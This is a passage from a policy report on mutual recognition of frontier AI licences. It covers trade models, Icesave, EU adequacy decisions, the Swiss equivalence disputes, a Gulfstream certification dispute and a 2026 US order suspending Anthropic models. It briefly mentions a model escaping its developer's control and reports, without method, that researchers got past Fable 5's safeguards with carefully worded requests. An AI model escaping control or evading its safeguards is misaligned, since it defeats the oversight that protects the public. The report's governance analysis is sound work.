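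Under mutual recognition, a government that requires the cleaner version raises its firm's costs in both markets, but the other country benefits from the cleaner exports, so the government acts too late. Under national treatment, the government counts all the harm in its own market but ignores the foreign firm's profits, so it acts too soon.

In a numerical example based on Costinot's equations, the cleaner version costs 0.1 more per unit, on a scale where the most any buyer would pay is 1. The two countries together do best if they require the cleaner version once the harm per unit exceeds about 0.13. Under national treatment they require it at about 0.10, and under mutual recognition only at about 0.30. Between 0.13 and 0.30, mutual recognition leaves the harmful version on sale although both countries would be better off without it. Above 0.30 the two rules have the same result, because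 the harm at home is enough by itself to make each government require the cleaner version.

The prediction that mutual recognition loosens standards assumes that governments will sacrifice consumers' interests for their firms' profits. In the model they always will, but Costinot notes that this may not hold under other forms of competition, such as price competition. The effect would return if governments gave extra weight to industry's profits. Common minimum requirements, which the EU sets before it applies mutual recognition, reduce the problem but do not remove it unless they settle every important detail. A strict country also loses more from mutual recognition if its partner cares less about the harm.

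Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, consider a different motive. In their model, many firms can enter the market, and governments want them to set up at home because local products reach consumers without shipping costs. Firms adapt their products to each country's tastes but pay extra for every difference between versions. If a product affects only the person who buys it, firms choose the versions that are best for the world as a whole. The problem is then that governments burden imports to attract firms. Mutual recognition solves this completely, provided each government may set at least two standards, one suited to home sales and one to exports.

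The result changes if a product also harms people who did not buy it. A government can then relax its export standard a little, attract more firms and leave foreign consumers with the damage. Firms also pick whichever recognised standard is most profitable. Grossman and colleagues conclude that governments should negotiate standards directly for products where such harm is severe, and could rely on mutual recognition for other products.

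Neither model was built for AI, and neither includes a regulator that misjudges a product. But although they assume different motives, in both of them mutual recognition works badly for products that harm third parties, and such harm is the main reason for licensing frontier models. A state applying this result could accept foreign rules on how clearly a chatbot displays its prices, but would negotiate a common limit on how much help an AI model may give with weapons before accepting any foreign licences.

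As a partial safeguard, EU law lets a firm rely on mutual recognition only for a product that it lawfully markets in another member state. Grossman and colleagues, who assume no harm to third parties, treat this condition as a nuisance because a firm may have to offer its export version at home too. For dangerous products, the condition has an advantage, because the home government's own residents share the risk. An AI agreement could similarly cover only models that the home state lets its own public use, with the same safeguards at home and abroad. It would need a stricter test than the EU's, under which a product label can serve as evidence and the firm need not prove any sales.

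### A minimum standard in numbers

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how recognition can work in both directions. Suppose a home state chooses a level of strictness, *s*. Each unit of strictness prevents harm worth *h* worldwide, and the home state would have borne a share *a* of that harm. Strictness also costs the home state something, such as testing and delayed products, and the cost rises ever faster, as *k*·*s*²/2. The home state therefore chooses *s* to maximise

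*a*·*h*·*s* − *k*·*s*²/2.

A little more strictness brings the state an extra benefit of *a*·*h* and an extra cost of *k*·*s*. The state raises strictness until the two are equal, at *s* = *a*·*h*/*k*. A government that counted harm to everyone would choose *s* = *h*/*k*. If *h* and *k* are both 1 and the home state bears a quarter of the harm (*a* = 0.25), it chooses 0.25, while the best level for the world is 1.

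Unconditional recognition can lead the home state to set strictness below 0.25. Before recognition, the accepting states' own reviews determined when a developer could sell there. Afterwards, a stricter home licence delays exports as well as domestic sales. If each unit of strictness costs the home state 0.1 in lost export profits, it chooses a strictness of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15.

Suppose the accepting states recognise only licences from countries that reach a minimum strictness, *m*. Leaving aside the effect on export profits, meeting this minimum leaves the home state worse off by (*m* − 0.25)²/2 than at the level it would have chosen. Everyone else gains three quarters of the additional harm prevented.

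| Minimum demanded | Cost to the home state | Gain to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The home state complies if recognition is worth more to it than what it loses by complying. It loses little by meeting a modest minimum, which brings a third of the possible gain. It loses more in the last step, from 0.75 to 1, than in the first two steps combined.

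The value of recognition depends on what happens without it. If developers can still apply for a separate licence in each accepting state, recognition saves them only the repeated reviews. If that saving is worth 0.05 to the home state, it would accept a minimum strictness of up to about 0.57. If the accepting states insisted on 1, the home state would refuse and keep its strictness at 0.25, less than half of the 0.57 they could have had. They could successfully insist on 1 if developers without recognition lost access to the foreign markets and those markets were worth 0.3 to the home state.

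This calculation assumes that everyone can observe how strict the home state is, but a government could write a minimum of 1 into its law and enforce 0.25. Governments also disagree about *h*. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will see most of the minimum as a burden that benefits no one, and will suspect that the accepting states just want to hold back its developers.

### Icesave

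In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, began offering British savers online accounts under the name Icesave. It extended the offer to the Netherlands in May 2008. Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, where a bank authorised by one member can open branches in all the others. The Icelandic supervisor was responsible for Landsbanki's solvency, and an Icelandic fund guaranteed about the first €20,000 of each deposit. British and Dutch supervisors had only limited powers over the branches, mainly over their ready cash.

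Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008. Its Icesave accounts had more than 400,000 customers in Britain and the Netherlands, more than Iceland's population of about 320,000. Iceland's guarantee fund could not pay them. Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new bank, where customers kept access to their money, and left the foreign deposits in the failed one. The British and Dutch governments compensated most of the savers and then asked Iceland for repayment. Icelandic voters rejected two repayment agreements, and in January 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that the state did not have to cover the fund's shortfall in a crisis of that size. The failed bank's estate had repaid these claims by early 2016, but for years the host governments had borne the cost without knowing whether they would be repaid.

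The case shows what can happen when most of a company's customers live outside the state that supervises it. It is weaker evidence that recognition tempts a state to loosen its rules on purpose. Iceland applied the same European banking directives as other members, and its government had strong reasons to prevent the collapse, which caused a deep recession at home. Landsbanki could raise money abroad so quickly because other countries had agreed to rely on Icelandic supervision. The supervisor's capacity did not keep up, and it lacked the staff to oversee banks that had grown to many times the size of the economy.

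An AI developer could outgrow its regulator even faster, since it needs no branches to serve millions of people abroad. Accepting states could cap the number of users covered by recognition until they have checked that the home regulator can supervise a developer with more. They could also agree beforehand who compensates victims, which European governments had not settled clearly enough in 2008.

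### Reforms made to win recognition

Data protection offers the best examples of states that became stricter to gain recognition. Japan amended its privacy law in 2015 and created an independent Personal Information Protection Commission, which took over supervision from several ministries. These reforms brought Japan closer to EU standards, but the European Commission still saw gaps. Japan filled them with binding supplementary rules for personal data from the EU. For instance, the rules treat information about a person's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, and protect data that a company plans to delete within six months. In January 2019 the EU adopted an adequacy decision for Japan, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely.

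The supplementary rules did not protect data that companies collected in Japan. A home state could similarly require strict tests only for AI models that its developers export. That would satisfy an accepting state worried about its own users, but not one worried about criminals in the home state using a model to attack targets abroad. In 2020 Japan abolished the six-month exception for domestic data as well, which made at least one of the special rules general.

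In South Korea, the EU objected mainly to the regulator. The country already had a demanding privacy law, but its data protection commission shared enforcement with ministries and lacked sufficient powers of its own. Amendments in force since August 2020 made it an independent agency that could investigate and punish companies, and the EU recognised South Korea in December 2021. The same amendments also loosened some rules by letting companies use data for statistics and research without consent once they had replaced names and other identifying details. The government wanted both changes for domestic reasons as well.

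Argentina and Uruguay also reformed their systems to win an adequacy decision, according to Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *International regulatory cooperation and services trade*. Their experience then supported work on data protection standards elsewhere in the region.

These four countries all succeeded, which makes the incentive look more reliable than it is. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU has recognised only a small share of the many countries with laws modelled on its own. The EU has also recognised arrangements with the United States, which has no such general law. The Commission openly considers its political relationship with a country when deciding whether to begin talks. A government that expects politics to decide the outcome has less reason to start an expensive reform.

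### How much trade recognition creates

A government deciding whether to reform will want to know how much recognition increases trade, and the effect differs widely between agreements. *Your assessment is welcome here* (Blyde, 2023) found that an arrangement on electronics between Mexico, the United States and Canada increased exports of the products it covered by around 23 per cent. *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade?* (Jang), which examined 34 countries and 22 manufacturing sectors from 1995 to 2009, found that the effect varied with the type of agreement, the time since it took effect, the country and the industry.

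Adequacy decisions are a closer comparison for AI because they concern digital services and one side grants them. Ferracane and colleagues estimated their effect on trade with a gravity model, which explains trade between two countries by factors such as their size, distance and existing agreements. They used data from 1995 to 2020 and controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for trends in their trade.

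The results depended on the method. An analysis of the total value of digital trade alone found that the EU's arrangements with the United States raised it by 7 to 8 per cent, but that the other adequacy decisions had no detectable effect. An analysis of all industries, which tested whether digital trade grew faster than the rest, found that the other decisions raised it by roughly 6 to 9 per cent. This second effect disappeared when the definition of digital trade was widened to include business, financial and health services. In the study published under the same title, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026) estimated that digital trade with the EU increased by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-digital trade. They also found that recognised countries traded more with one another, but only if the United States was among them.

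Their study of Argentina and Uruguay gives larger estimates for trade with other recognised countries. Argentina's exports of digitally deliverable services rose by about 28 per cent, and Uruguay's by 11 per cent. The effect may take five years or more to appear in full. The data in the larger study end in 2020, so they cover less than two years of Japan's adequacy decision and none of South Korea's, and can't show whether the two Asian reforms were worthwhile.

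Adequacy makes access to the European market cheaper, but companies in countries without it can still receive European data under approved contracts. Similarly, recognition of an AI licence might save a developer only a second review. The estimates would be a poor guide to a regime in which developers without recognition could not sell at all, because recognition would then matter much more to them. The estimates also measure only trade, not whether recognition made electronics safer or protected personal data better.

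### Harm that refusal does not stop

A country can keep out dangerous toasters by refusing to recognise foreign licences for them. Refusing to recognise a foreign AI licence protects it less. A criminal abroad could still use the model to attack the country's hospitals. Trager and colleagues note that someone could release a biological agent far from where AI helped to design it. If the developer has published the model's weights, people inside the country can still download them. A model could also escape its developer's control before the developer applies for any foreign licence.

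Suppose a state expects a foreign model to cause 10 units of harm to its population, 4 from users inside the country and 6 from elsewhere. Refusing to license the model would prevent at most 4 units, and the state would lose the model's benefits. If the threat of refusal persuades the model's home regulator to require safeguards that halve the harm everywhere, the state avoids 5 units and can still admit the model. If the threat fails and the state carries it out, at least 6 units remain.

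For harm that crosses borders, refusing recognition therefore works largely as an incentive for better safety rules, and the threat to refuse must be credible. Developers may doubt that a government will cut its own companies and hospitals off from a leading model for long. Several countries acting together can threaten a larger loss of sales, though each will be tempted to make an exception for a model it badly wants. The threat is also weaker if an accepting state uses it for unrelated aims, such as winning a tariff dispute, because the home state can no longer expect better safety rules to secure recognition.

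Costinot also considers products whose pollution spreads to both countries, and expects the basic incentives to stay the same, though under mutual recognition a government would take into account the harm its firm's exports do to its own residents. Similarly, an AI developer's home state would have some reason to worry about foreign users who might attack it, but would still give too little weight to attacks on everyone else.

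### Making chip imports depend on a certified regime

A stronger incentive would be to restrict access to the computing power that developers need for training. Like Trager and colleagues, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to certify national AI regimes, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries without a certificate. This agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards.

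This would make weak rules less attractive, and a shortage of chips might also keep a developer from training a dangerous model in the first place, whereas refusing a licence leaves the model in existence. Belfield particularly wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. Chip suppliers would have their own reasons to take part, because an unsafe model from such a haven could harm them and undercut companies that follow stricter rules.

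The proposal relies on the concentrated supply chain for advanced chips. Only one company can carry out some of the manufacturing steps, and most of the critical companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording every transfer in a register, which could start with reports from six companies. Exports would depend on certification only after audits and security features on the chips had been introduced. A country could not avoid the rule for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

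Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, the development of rival chips and research into methods that need less computing power. In 2024 Belfield considered smuggling small and thought independent supply chains were years away, but both judgements need regular updating. Countries without certification might also see the agreement as unfairly dividing countries into those allowed to have advanced AI and those that are not. Belfield expects China to object, but argues that certification would at least offer it a way to regain access to chips that American export controls then denied it. The agreement also depends on the best models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. If methods that use far fewer chips could produce equally good models, withholding chips would do little to stop uncertified countries from developing them.

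A more basic objection is that the few states that host frontier developers may not need foreign approval. The United States is home to the main chip designers and most of the leading developers, so a chip agreement could not work without it, and it would be very unlikely to vote to cut off its own supply. China has a large home market and a growing chip industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar limit, since it accepted five countries as nuclear powers and mainly stopped others from joining them. A chip agreement would likewise put most pressure on newcomers, such as the Gulf states, which import many advanced chips. It could stop a new haven from appearing, but would do little about weak rules in the United States or China.

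The leading states do care somewhat about foreign approval, however. American developers earn money abroad and would lose some of it if the EU and other large markets jointly refused their models. Large countries also bear more of the worldwide harm, so in the simple calculation above they choose stricter rules than small ones even without pressure. And some of the countries that want mandatory tests control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, which signed the September call for such tests, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip lithography machines. But those machines contain American components, so the Dutch government could hardly use them to pressure Washington without risking ASML's supply of parts.

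## Political pressure on recognition decisions

A government can refuse to recognise a foreign regime even when its own experts have found nothing wrong with it. The law usually sets conditions for recognition but lets the government choose which countries to assess, how much weight to give each gap, how long recognition lasts and whether to recognise a country that meets the conditions. Foreign governments and companies therefore press for the decision they want, and the deciding government can ask for something in return.

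*Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* (Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan, 2025) describes four considerations that the European Commission published in 2017 for choosing which countries to talk to about data protection. They are how much data flows from the EU to the country, whether the country's privacy law could serve as a model for its region, trade, and "the overall political relationship". Andorra, Argentina, Israel and Uruguay asked for an assessment through their ambassadors or missions to the EU. For foreign stock exchanges, the Commission acts at the request of a member state's financial regulator, so a country needs one of those regulators to make the request for it.

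Political pressure can also influence how a state judges the gaps between its own licensing regime and another's. A minister can call a missing test for biological weapons a detail or a decisive flaw, depending on whether they want an AI agreement. Short recognition periods let the accepting state bargain again at every renewal. In December 2018, the European Commission explained its treatment of Switzerland in a press release carried by Mondo Visione, writing that "there is no automatic right to equivalence".

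### Swiss stock exchanges

Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade shares on European exchanges and similar venues, or on foreign ones that the Commission has found equivalent. The rule applies to shares that trade regularly on European venues, which included those of most large Swiss companies. Without an equivalence decision, a bank in Frankfurt would have had to stop buying those shares in Zurich, where most of the trading took place.

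The law requires a foreign country to authorise its exchanges and supervise them effectively, have clear rules on which securities they may trade, make companies inform investors regularly, and prevent insider dealing and market manipulation. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441*, adopted on 21 December 2017, the European Commission found that Switzerland met all four conditions, but it limited the decision to one year. Before extending it, the Commission was to consider in particular the progress towards a treaty on a "common institutional framework". This treaty was to settle how Switzerland would take over new EU law in the areas where it takes part in the single market, and how the two sides would resolve disputes.

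The Swiss think tank foraus pointed out in *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch* that the United States, Australia and Hong Kong had received equivalence without such a time limit. A draft leaked in November 2017 had also contained neither a time limit nor a link to the treaty. The European Commission (2017) defended the difference in its press release. It said that Swiss trading affected European markets more because European venues traded every share in the Swiss index of the 20 largest companies, and that the two sides' close commercial ties required a special framework. It added that the Swiss government wanted to conclude the treaty by the end of 2018. The size of the Swiss market is a good reason to watch its exchanges closely, but not a reason to think that a treaty about other subjects would make them safer.

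A year later, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018), the European Commission repeated its analysis almost word for word, again finding that Switzerland met all four conditions, and this time granted recognition for six months. Negotiators had agreed on a full draft of the treaty, and the Swiss government was consulting the country on it. Regulation Tomorrow (2018) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission's vice-president for financial services, said the extension should give Switzerland time to finish. Switzerland did not sign. Recognition ended on 30 June 2019 for lack of progress on the treaty, according to Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019). In *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* (2019), the Swiss Bankers Association complained that Switzerland had long met every requirement, as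 the Commission itself had twice found.

Switzerland had prepared a response in an ordinance of November 2018, which required foreign exchanges to get Swiss permission to trade shares in Swiss companies. From 1 July 2019 it withheld that permission from EU exchanges, which had to stop trading Swiss shares. As the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Look back*, the EU's rule covered only shares traded on EU venues, so it no longer applied to Swiss ones. A bank in Frankfurt could therefore keep buying them in Zurich. EU exchanges lost the business, while Swiss companies lost the option of listing in both markets and found it harder to pay for European takeovers with their own shares.

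After Britain left the EU, it kept nearly the same share-trading rules. It recognised the Swiss exchanges from 3 February 2021, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). Switzerland then let British exchanges trade Swiss shares again. Britain and the EU thus reached opposite decisions about the same exchanges under similar law, which is hard to explain by anything in Swiss regulation.

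The dispute with the EU faded without a new equivalence decision. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to lift EU stock market restrictions from May* reported that by spring 2024 the EU had changed its rules and no longer restricted trade in Swiss shares. Switzerland ended its countermeasure on 1 May 2025 but still wants recognition, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025).

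### Swiss medical devices

Under a 1999 agreement, Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's certificates for medical devices and other products. Stricter EU rules for medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, and the agreement needed an update to cover them. The EU had said that it would not update the agreement unless the two sides also concluded an institutional treaty. The ECA Academy's *EU-Switzerland* reports that the EU offered a limited change with a transition period on 30 March, but that the two sides could not agree. On the day the new rules took effect, the Swiss government announced that it would not sign the treaty, according to the Swiss law firm Streichenberg, and recognition for medical devices lapsed, even for existing certificates.

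Manufacturers on each side now needed an authorised representative on the other. The EU also shut the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, out of its device database and joint market surveillance, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health. A political dispute about market access therefore left Swissmedic with less information about dangerous implants. Switzerland had no good countermeasure because its hospitals needed European devices. It chose to accept European certificates unilaterally, as the Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices* page explains, and received nothing in return.

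The EU ended this recognition without having to revoke anything, by changing its own rules and then declining to update the agreement. Rules for frontier AI will probably change much more often than rules for hip implants, so an AI agreement that covered only the law in force at signing would give the accepting state new leverage every year or two. The parties could instead agree that recognition continues for a fixed period after a change, while experts check whether the home state's rules still suffice.

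Switzerland and the EU signed a new package of agreements on 2 March 2026. It would update mutual recognition across twenty product sectors, but only after both sides ratify it, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Switzerland would adopt new EU law in the areas covered as it develops and, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs emphasises, help shape it. The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). The upper house of the Swiss parliament has approved most of it with amendments, and the lower house takes it up this winter. A referendum looks inevitable, but lower-house committees disagree about how to put the deals to a vote, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026).

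If Swiss voters agree, the EU will have obtained much of what it asked for in 2017. That result is hard to attribute to the pressure on the stock exchanges, because Switzerland largely neutralised it. The loss of medical device recognition did more harm, and the prospect of other agreements lapsing in the same way may have helped persuade the Swiss government to resume negotiations. But Switzerland would have had reason enough to negotiate anyway, because the EU is its largest trading partner.

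### Gulfstream and Bombardier

In the dispute over Gulfstream business jets, the manufacturer's home state, the United States, applied the pressure, whereas in Switzerland's case the accepting state did. On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that Canada had wrongly refused to certify the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800. He declared that until Canada certified them, the United States was "decertifying" the Global Express jets of Gulfstream's Canadian competitor Bombardier and all other aircraft made in Canada. He also threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft. Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (2026) reported that 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft were registered in the United States, including many that American airlines use on regional routes.

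Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, had a technical objection to at least two of the models. Water dissolved in jet fuel can freeze and block the fuel supply. Gulfstream had not finished full-scale tests of this for the G700 and G800, so the FAA certified them with a temporary exemption. The tests were due by the end of June 2026. European and British regulators agreed to similar temporary arrangements. Faust (2026), in *Canadian aircraft decertification*, found Transport Canada's objection in the published comments on the European proposal of May 2024, a procedure unrelated to the trade dispute. Transport Canada argued that draining water from the tanks every day would not remove water dissolved in the fuel, and asked for representative full-scale tests.

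On 30 January a White House official said the administration did not mean to decertify Canadian-built aircraft already flying in the United States. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said certification of the Gulfstream jets was "well underway" and that nobody should politicise it. Canada then cleared the G500 and G600, followed by the G700 and G800 on 23 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026).

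The last approval came 25 days after the threat, which suggests but does not prove that the threat caused the approvals. Joly's statement suggests that Transport Canada was close to finishing anyway, but a minister under pressure would say this whether or not it was true. Some influence is likely, because the FAA had certified the G500 in 2018 and the G600 in 2019, and an approval that is years late rarely arrives by chance within four weeks of a presidential threat. Canada also approved the G700 and G800 four months before the American deadline for the icing tests. Either Gulfstream had finished early, or Transport Canada accepted less than it had asked for in 2024. Transport Canada's file would show which, and whether any engineer changed a technical judgement or managers only gave the applications priority. Politics would have overridden a safety decision only if a technical judgement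 had changed.

Trump may not have had the power to carry out the threat. The FAA decides on certificates, and Khaleej Times noted that existing rules appear to let it revoke them only for safety reasons. Faust cites the statute on such decisions, which refers to safety and the public interest in air commerce, and considers it a poor fit for a trade grievance. The tariff had a stronger legal basis, but the procedure would have taken weeks or months. Even an unlawful threat can work, since Faust expected leasing companies and lenders to price in the risk at once, and the ministers responsible for a regulator may not want to wait for a court in another country to rule.

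For AI, this kind of pressure may matter more than the Swiss kind. Most accepting states will judge models from the United States or China, both of which can retaliate with tariffs or by withholding technology. The Korean regulator, for example, might accept most of an American evaluation but hold a model back because its safeguards fail in Korean. It would be in a much better position if it had published its test method before the model arrived. Transport Canada, by contrast, had left its objection in another regulator's files and had not published what evidence it still wanted or when it expected to decide. Faust, who regards the icing concern as real, thinks this silence made the delay look like a trade measure.

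### The June 2026 order and "trusted partners"

The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised a question similar to the one in recognition decisions, about which countries to trust, though it did not concern recognition itself. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5, a related model that is better at finding weaknesses in software, was open only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

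Researchers had shown that carefully worded requests could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic later found every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government lifted them on 30 June, and a small group of approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned a day later with additional safeguards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

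On 15 June, at a dinner during the G7 summit in Evian, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would preserve their access to the most advanced American models. The partners could have been countries or individual companies. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. As of December 2026, no such scheme exists.

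The home state uses export controls to decide who abroad may receive a model, while the accepting state decides on recognition. Neither decision implies the other. In June, a European government could have accepted every American test of Fable 5 without restoring any user's access. A trusted partner could also receive a model and still insist on testing it from scratch.

Choosing trusted partners and choosing whose licences to accept call for different criteria. When choosing partners, the United States would mainly consider whether a country can keep a model away from hostile users and whether the two governments have similar interests. When deciding whose licences to accept, it would consider how well the foreign regulator tests models. A neutral country with excellent testers might still be a poor choice of partner. If governments used one list for both decisions, they could accept licences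 from allies whose regulators test poorly.

The order treated a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence service alike, without selecting between countries. Officials began selecting afterwards, when they approved organisations one by one by a standard that nobody outside could see. RUSI asks who sets such tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. It contrasts the American approach, which uses a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which at least states publicly when the Commission may demand access to a model. Omran Sharaf, an official of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set common standards instead of having them imposed.

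The episode also affects recognition indirectly, because an accepting state that refuses an American model now has to consider that it could lose access to the next one, even if Washington never threatens this. A Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU's laws were not up for negotiation, but smaller countries may find this harder to say. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes early. It would build on a commitment in the US–EU trade framework to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity, which is so far only an intention.

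### Disagreements inside the EU over adequacy

Politics can also be the deciding factor in a favourable finding. Lynskey and colleagues compared the Commission's adequacy decisions with the opinions of the EU's data protection authorities, which sit on the European Data Protection Board. The Board must give an opinion on each new decision but cannot block it. A committee of member states can block a decision but never has. The Court of Justice can annul a decision later.

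Until 2018 the experts were involved much earlier, and the Board's predecessor often dealt with foreign authorities directly. For example, it asked New Zealand's privacy commissioner to clarify points in a report on the country's law, and sent Israel a letter on what needed reform. Now the Commission collects the information and passes it to the Board. By the time the Board gives its opinion, the Commission has often committed itself in public. In March 2022 President Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an agreement in principle on data transfers to the United States. The Board gave its opinion in February 2023, and the Commission adopted the decision in July. For the United Kingdom, the Commission published its draft decisions before receiving the Board's opinion in April 2021, and adopted them in June.

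The Commission is also more lenient in substance. It recognised Japan while the Board still had "a number of concerns". In 2001 the experts urged Canada to give sensitive data special protection, and wanted companies there to pass European data on to other countries only under a contract or similar safeguard. In January 2024 the Commission reviewed Canada and ten other countries and kept all eleven on the list, although Canadian law still required little more than transparency for such transfers. The Court had by then raised the standard to protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own.

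The Commission completed that review more than five and a half years after the EU's current data protection law took effect in 2018, and did not formally consult the Board. The law provides for the Board's opinion on, among other things, whether a country "no longer ensures" adequate protection. The Commission apparently takes this to mean that it need not consult the Board if it plans to find that protection is still adequate, so the Board would have a formal say only when the Commission already doubts a country's protection.

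Lynskey and colleagues conclude that the Commission has gained power at the experts' expense and departs from the Court's standards. Their evidence on procedure is strong because it rests mainly on public dates and documents, but their evidence on motives is weaker. The Commission may sincerely think that the Board asks for too much, and the Board's members are not accountable for the trade that a refusal would interrupt. But the Court has twice annulled decisions on the United States that the Commission had defended, so at least some of the experts' strictness reflected the law.

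An EU decision on foreign AI licences could have a worse form of the same weakness. The AI Office, which would have the technical knowledge, is part of the Commission, so the same institution would assess the foreign regulator and negotiate with its government. The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts could give a separate opinion, but the Act does not assign it this task.

### The case for discretion

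Governments have good reasons to keep some discretion over recognition. No country has a general duty to let another country's officials decide what is safe for its people, so recognition is a concession. If passing a technical test created a right to recognition, governments would be slower to begin assessments and write stricter tests. They may also want to start with countries whose cooperation they expect to last, because even a competent home regulator is of little use if it stops answering questions during a diplomatic dispute.

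Security is another reason for governments to keep discretion over recognition, and a strong one for frontier AI. A technical examination can show that a foreign regulator tests models well, but it cannot show that the regulator's government will not order a developer to build in a hidden function or hand over users' data. Much of the evidence on such risks comes from intelligence services, which cannot publish it. A state that had to recognise every competent regulator would have to ignore this evidence or reveal it.

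These arguments do not justify every political condition. One test is whether the condition would change how far the accepting state can rely on the licence. A condition that addresses the risk of a foreign government tampering with models passes this test, but a demand for lower tariffs on beef does not. The EU's proposed treaty with Switzerland fell in between. It would have kept Swiss product rules in line with European ones, which is relevant to medical devices. It was less relevant to stock exchanges, because the Commission had already found the Swiss rules equivalent and could have revoked recognition if they diverged.

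### Remedies

The most common proposal for limiting political pressure is to publish the criteria for recognition. But Switzerland met every published condition and still lost recognition, because the European Commission was free to add another. Criteria restrain a government only if the list is complete. An AI law could therefore list the technical conditions exhaustively and give ministers a separate, named power to refuse recognition on national security grounds. Ministers could still abuse that power to win a trade dispute with an ally, but they would have to make the awkward public claim that the ally was a security risk.

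The European Data Protection Board already gives the Commission a separate technical opinion on adequacy decisions, but the opinion is not binding and has not reliably changed the Commission's decisions. It has been more useful as a public record, because it shows outsiders where the Commission was more lenient than the experts. Similarly, outsiders know that Transport Canada's objection predated Trump's threat because the European regulator published it. For AI licences, the experts should report before ministers announce a political agreement, and again at every renewal. A government that departs from their opinion should have to respond to it point by point.

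Deadlines have a mixed record. The Commission's late review shows that a duty to review has little force if missing the date has no consequences. The Swiss expiry dates did have consequences, but they increased the pressure on Switzerland, because recognition ended automatically unless the Commission acted. The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if it passes without a decision. If an AI regime is already recognised and its regulator has cooperated with the review, recognition could continue until the accepting state makes a reasoned decision to end it. For a first application, granting recognition automatically after a missed deadline would be dangerous, since a slow office could end up admitting unsafe models. The government should instead have to explain the delay and set a new date. None of the three disputes tested such rules.

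The Commission's duty to give reasons did not stop it from tying its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges to a treaty, but it did give Switzerland warning. Switzerland could read in December 2017 what the Commission wanted, and it had a countermeasure ready a year later. A court can also examine written reasons. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such warning in June 2026, and the Commerce Department never published its letter.

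Appeals have so far mainly helped people who thought that recognition went too far. The two successful cases against adequacy decisions grew out of a privacy campaigner's complaints. A refused country or its developers would first have to show that they had a right a court could protect, which is difficult if recognition is a concession. Switzerland retaliated instead, which protected it better than any legal remedy. Few countries could do the same in AI, because the retaliation depended on controlling something that European firms wanted to keep buying.

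The law may have restrained the American threat to revoke Canadian aircraft certificates more effectively. A specialised agency held the power to revoke them, that power was tied to safety, and the White House dropped the most drastic reading of the threat within a day. It may have backed down simply to avoid grounding American airlines' regional jets, so the episode is only modest evidence that legal limits work. An AI law could do the same by letting only the regulator suspend a recognised licence, and only for listed reasons. Developers would also need a court that can act within weeks, because the model would be obsolete after two years of litigation.

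## Annulment by the courts

A court can annul the accepting state's recognition decision even when both governments want to keep it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has done this to two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a challenge to a third is pending.

### Safe Harbor

The European Commission recognised the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in July 2000. American companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against those that broke the promise. American national security requirements overrode the principles where the two conflicted.

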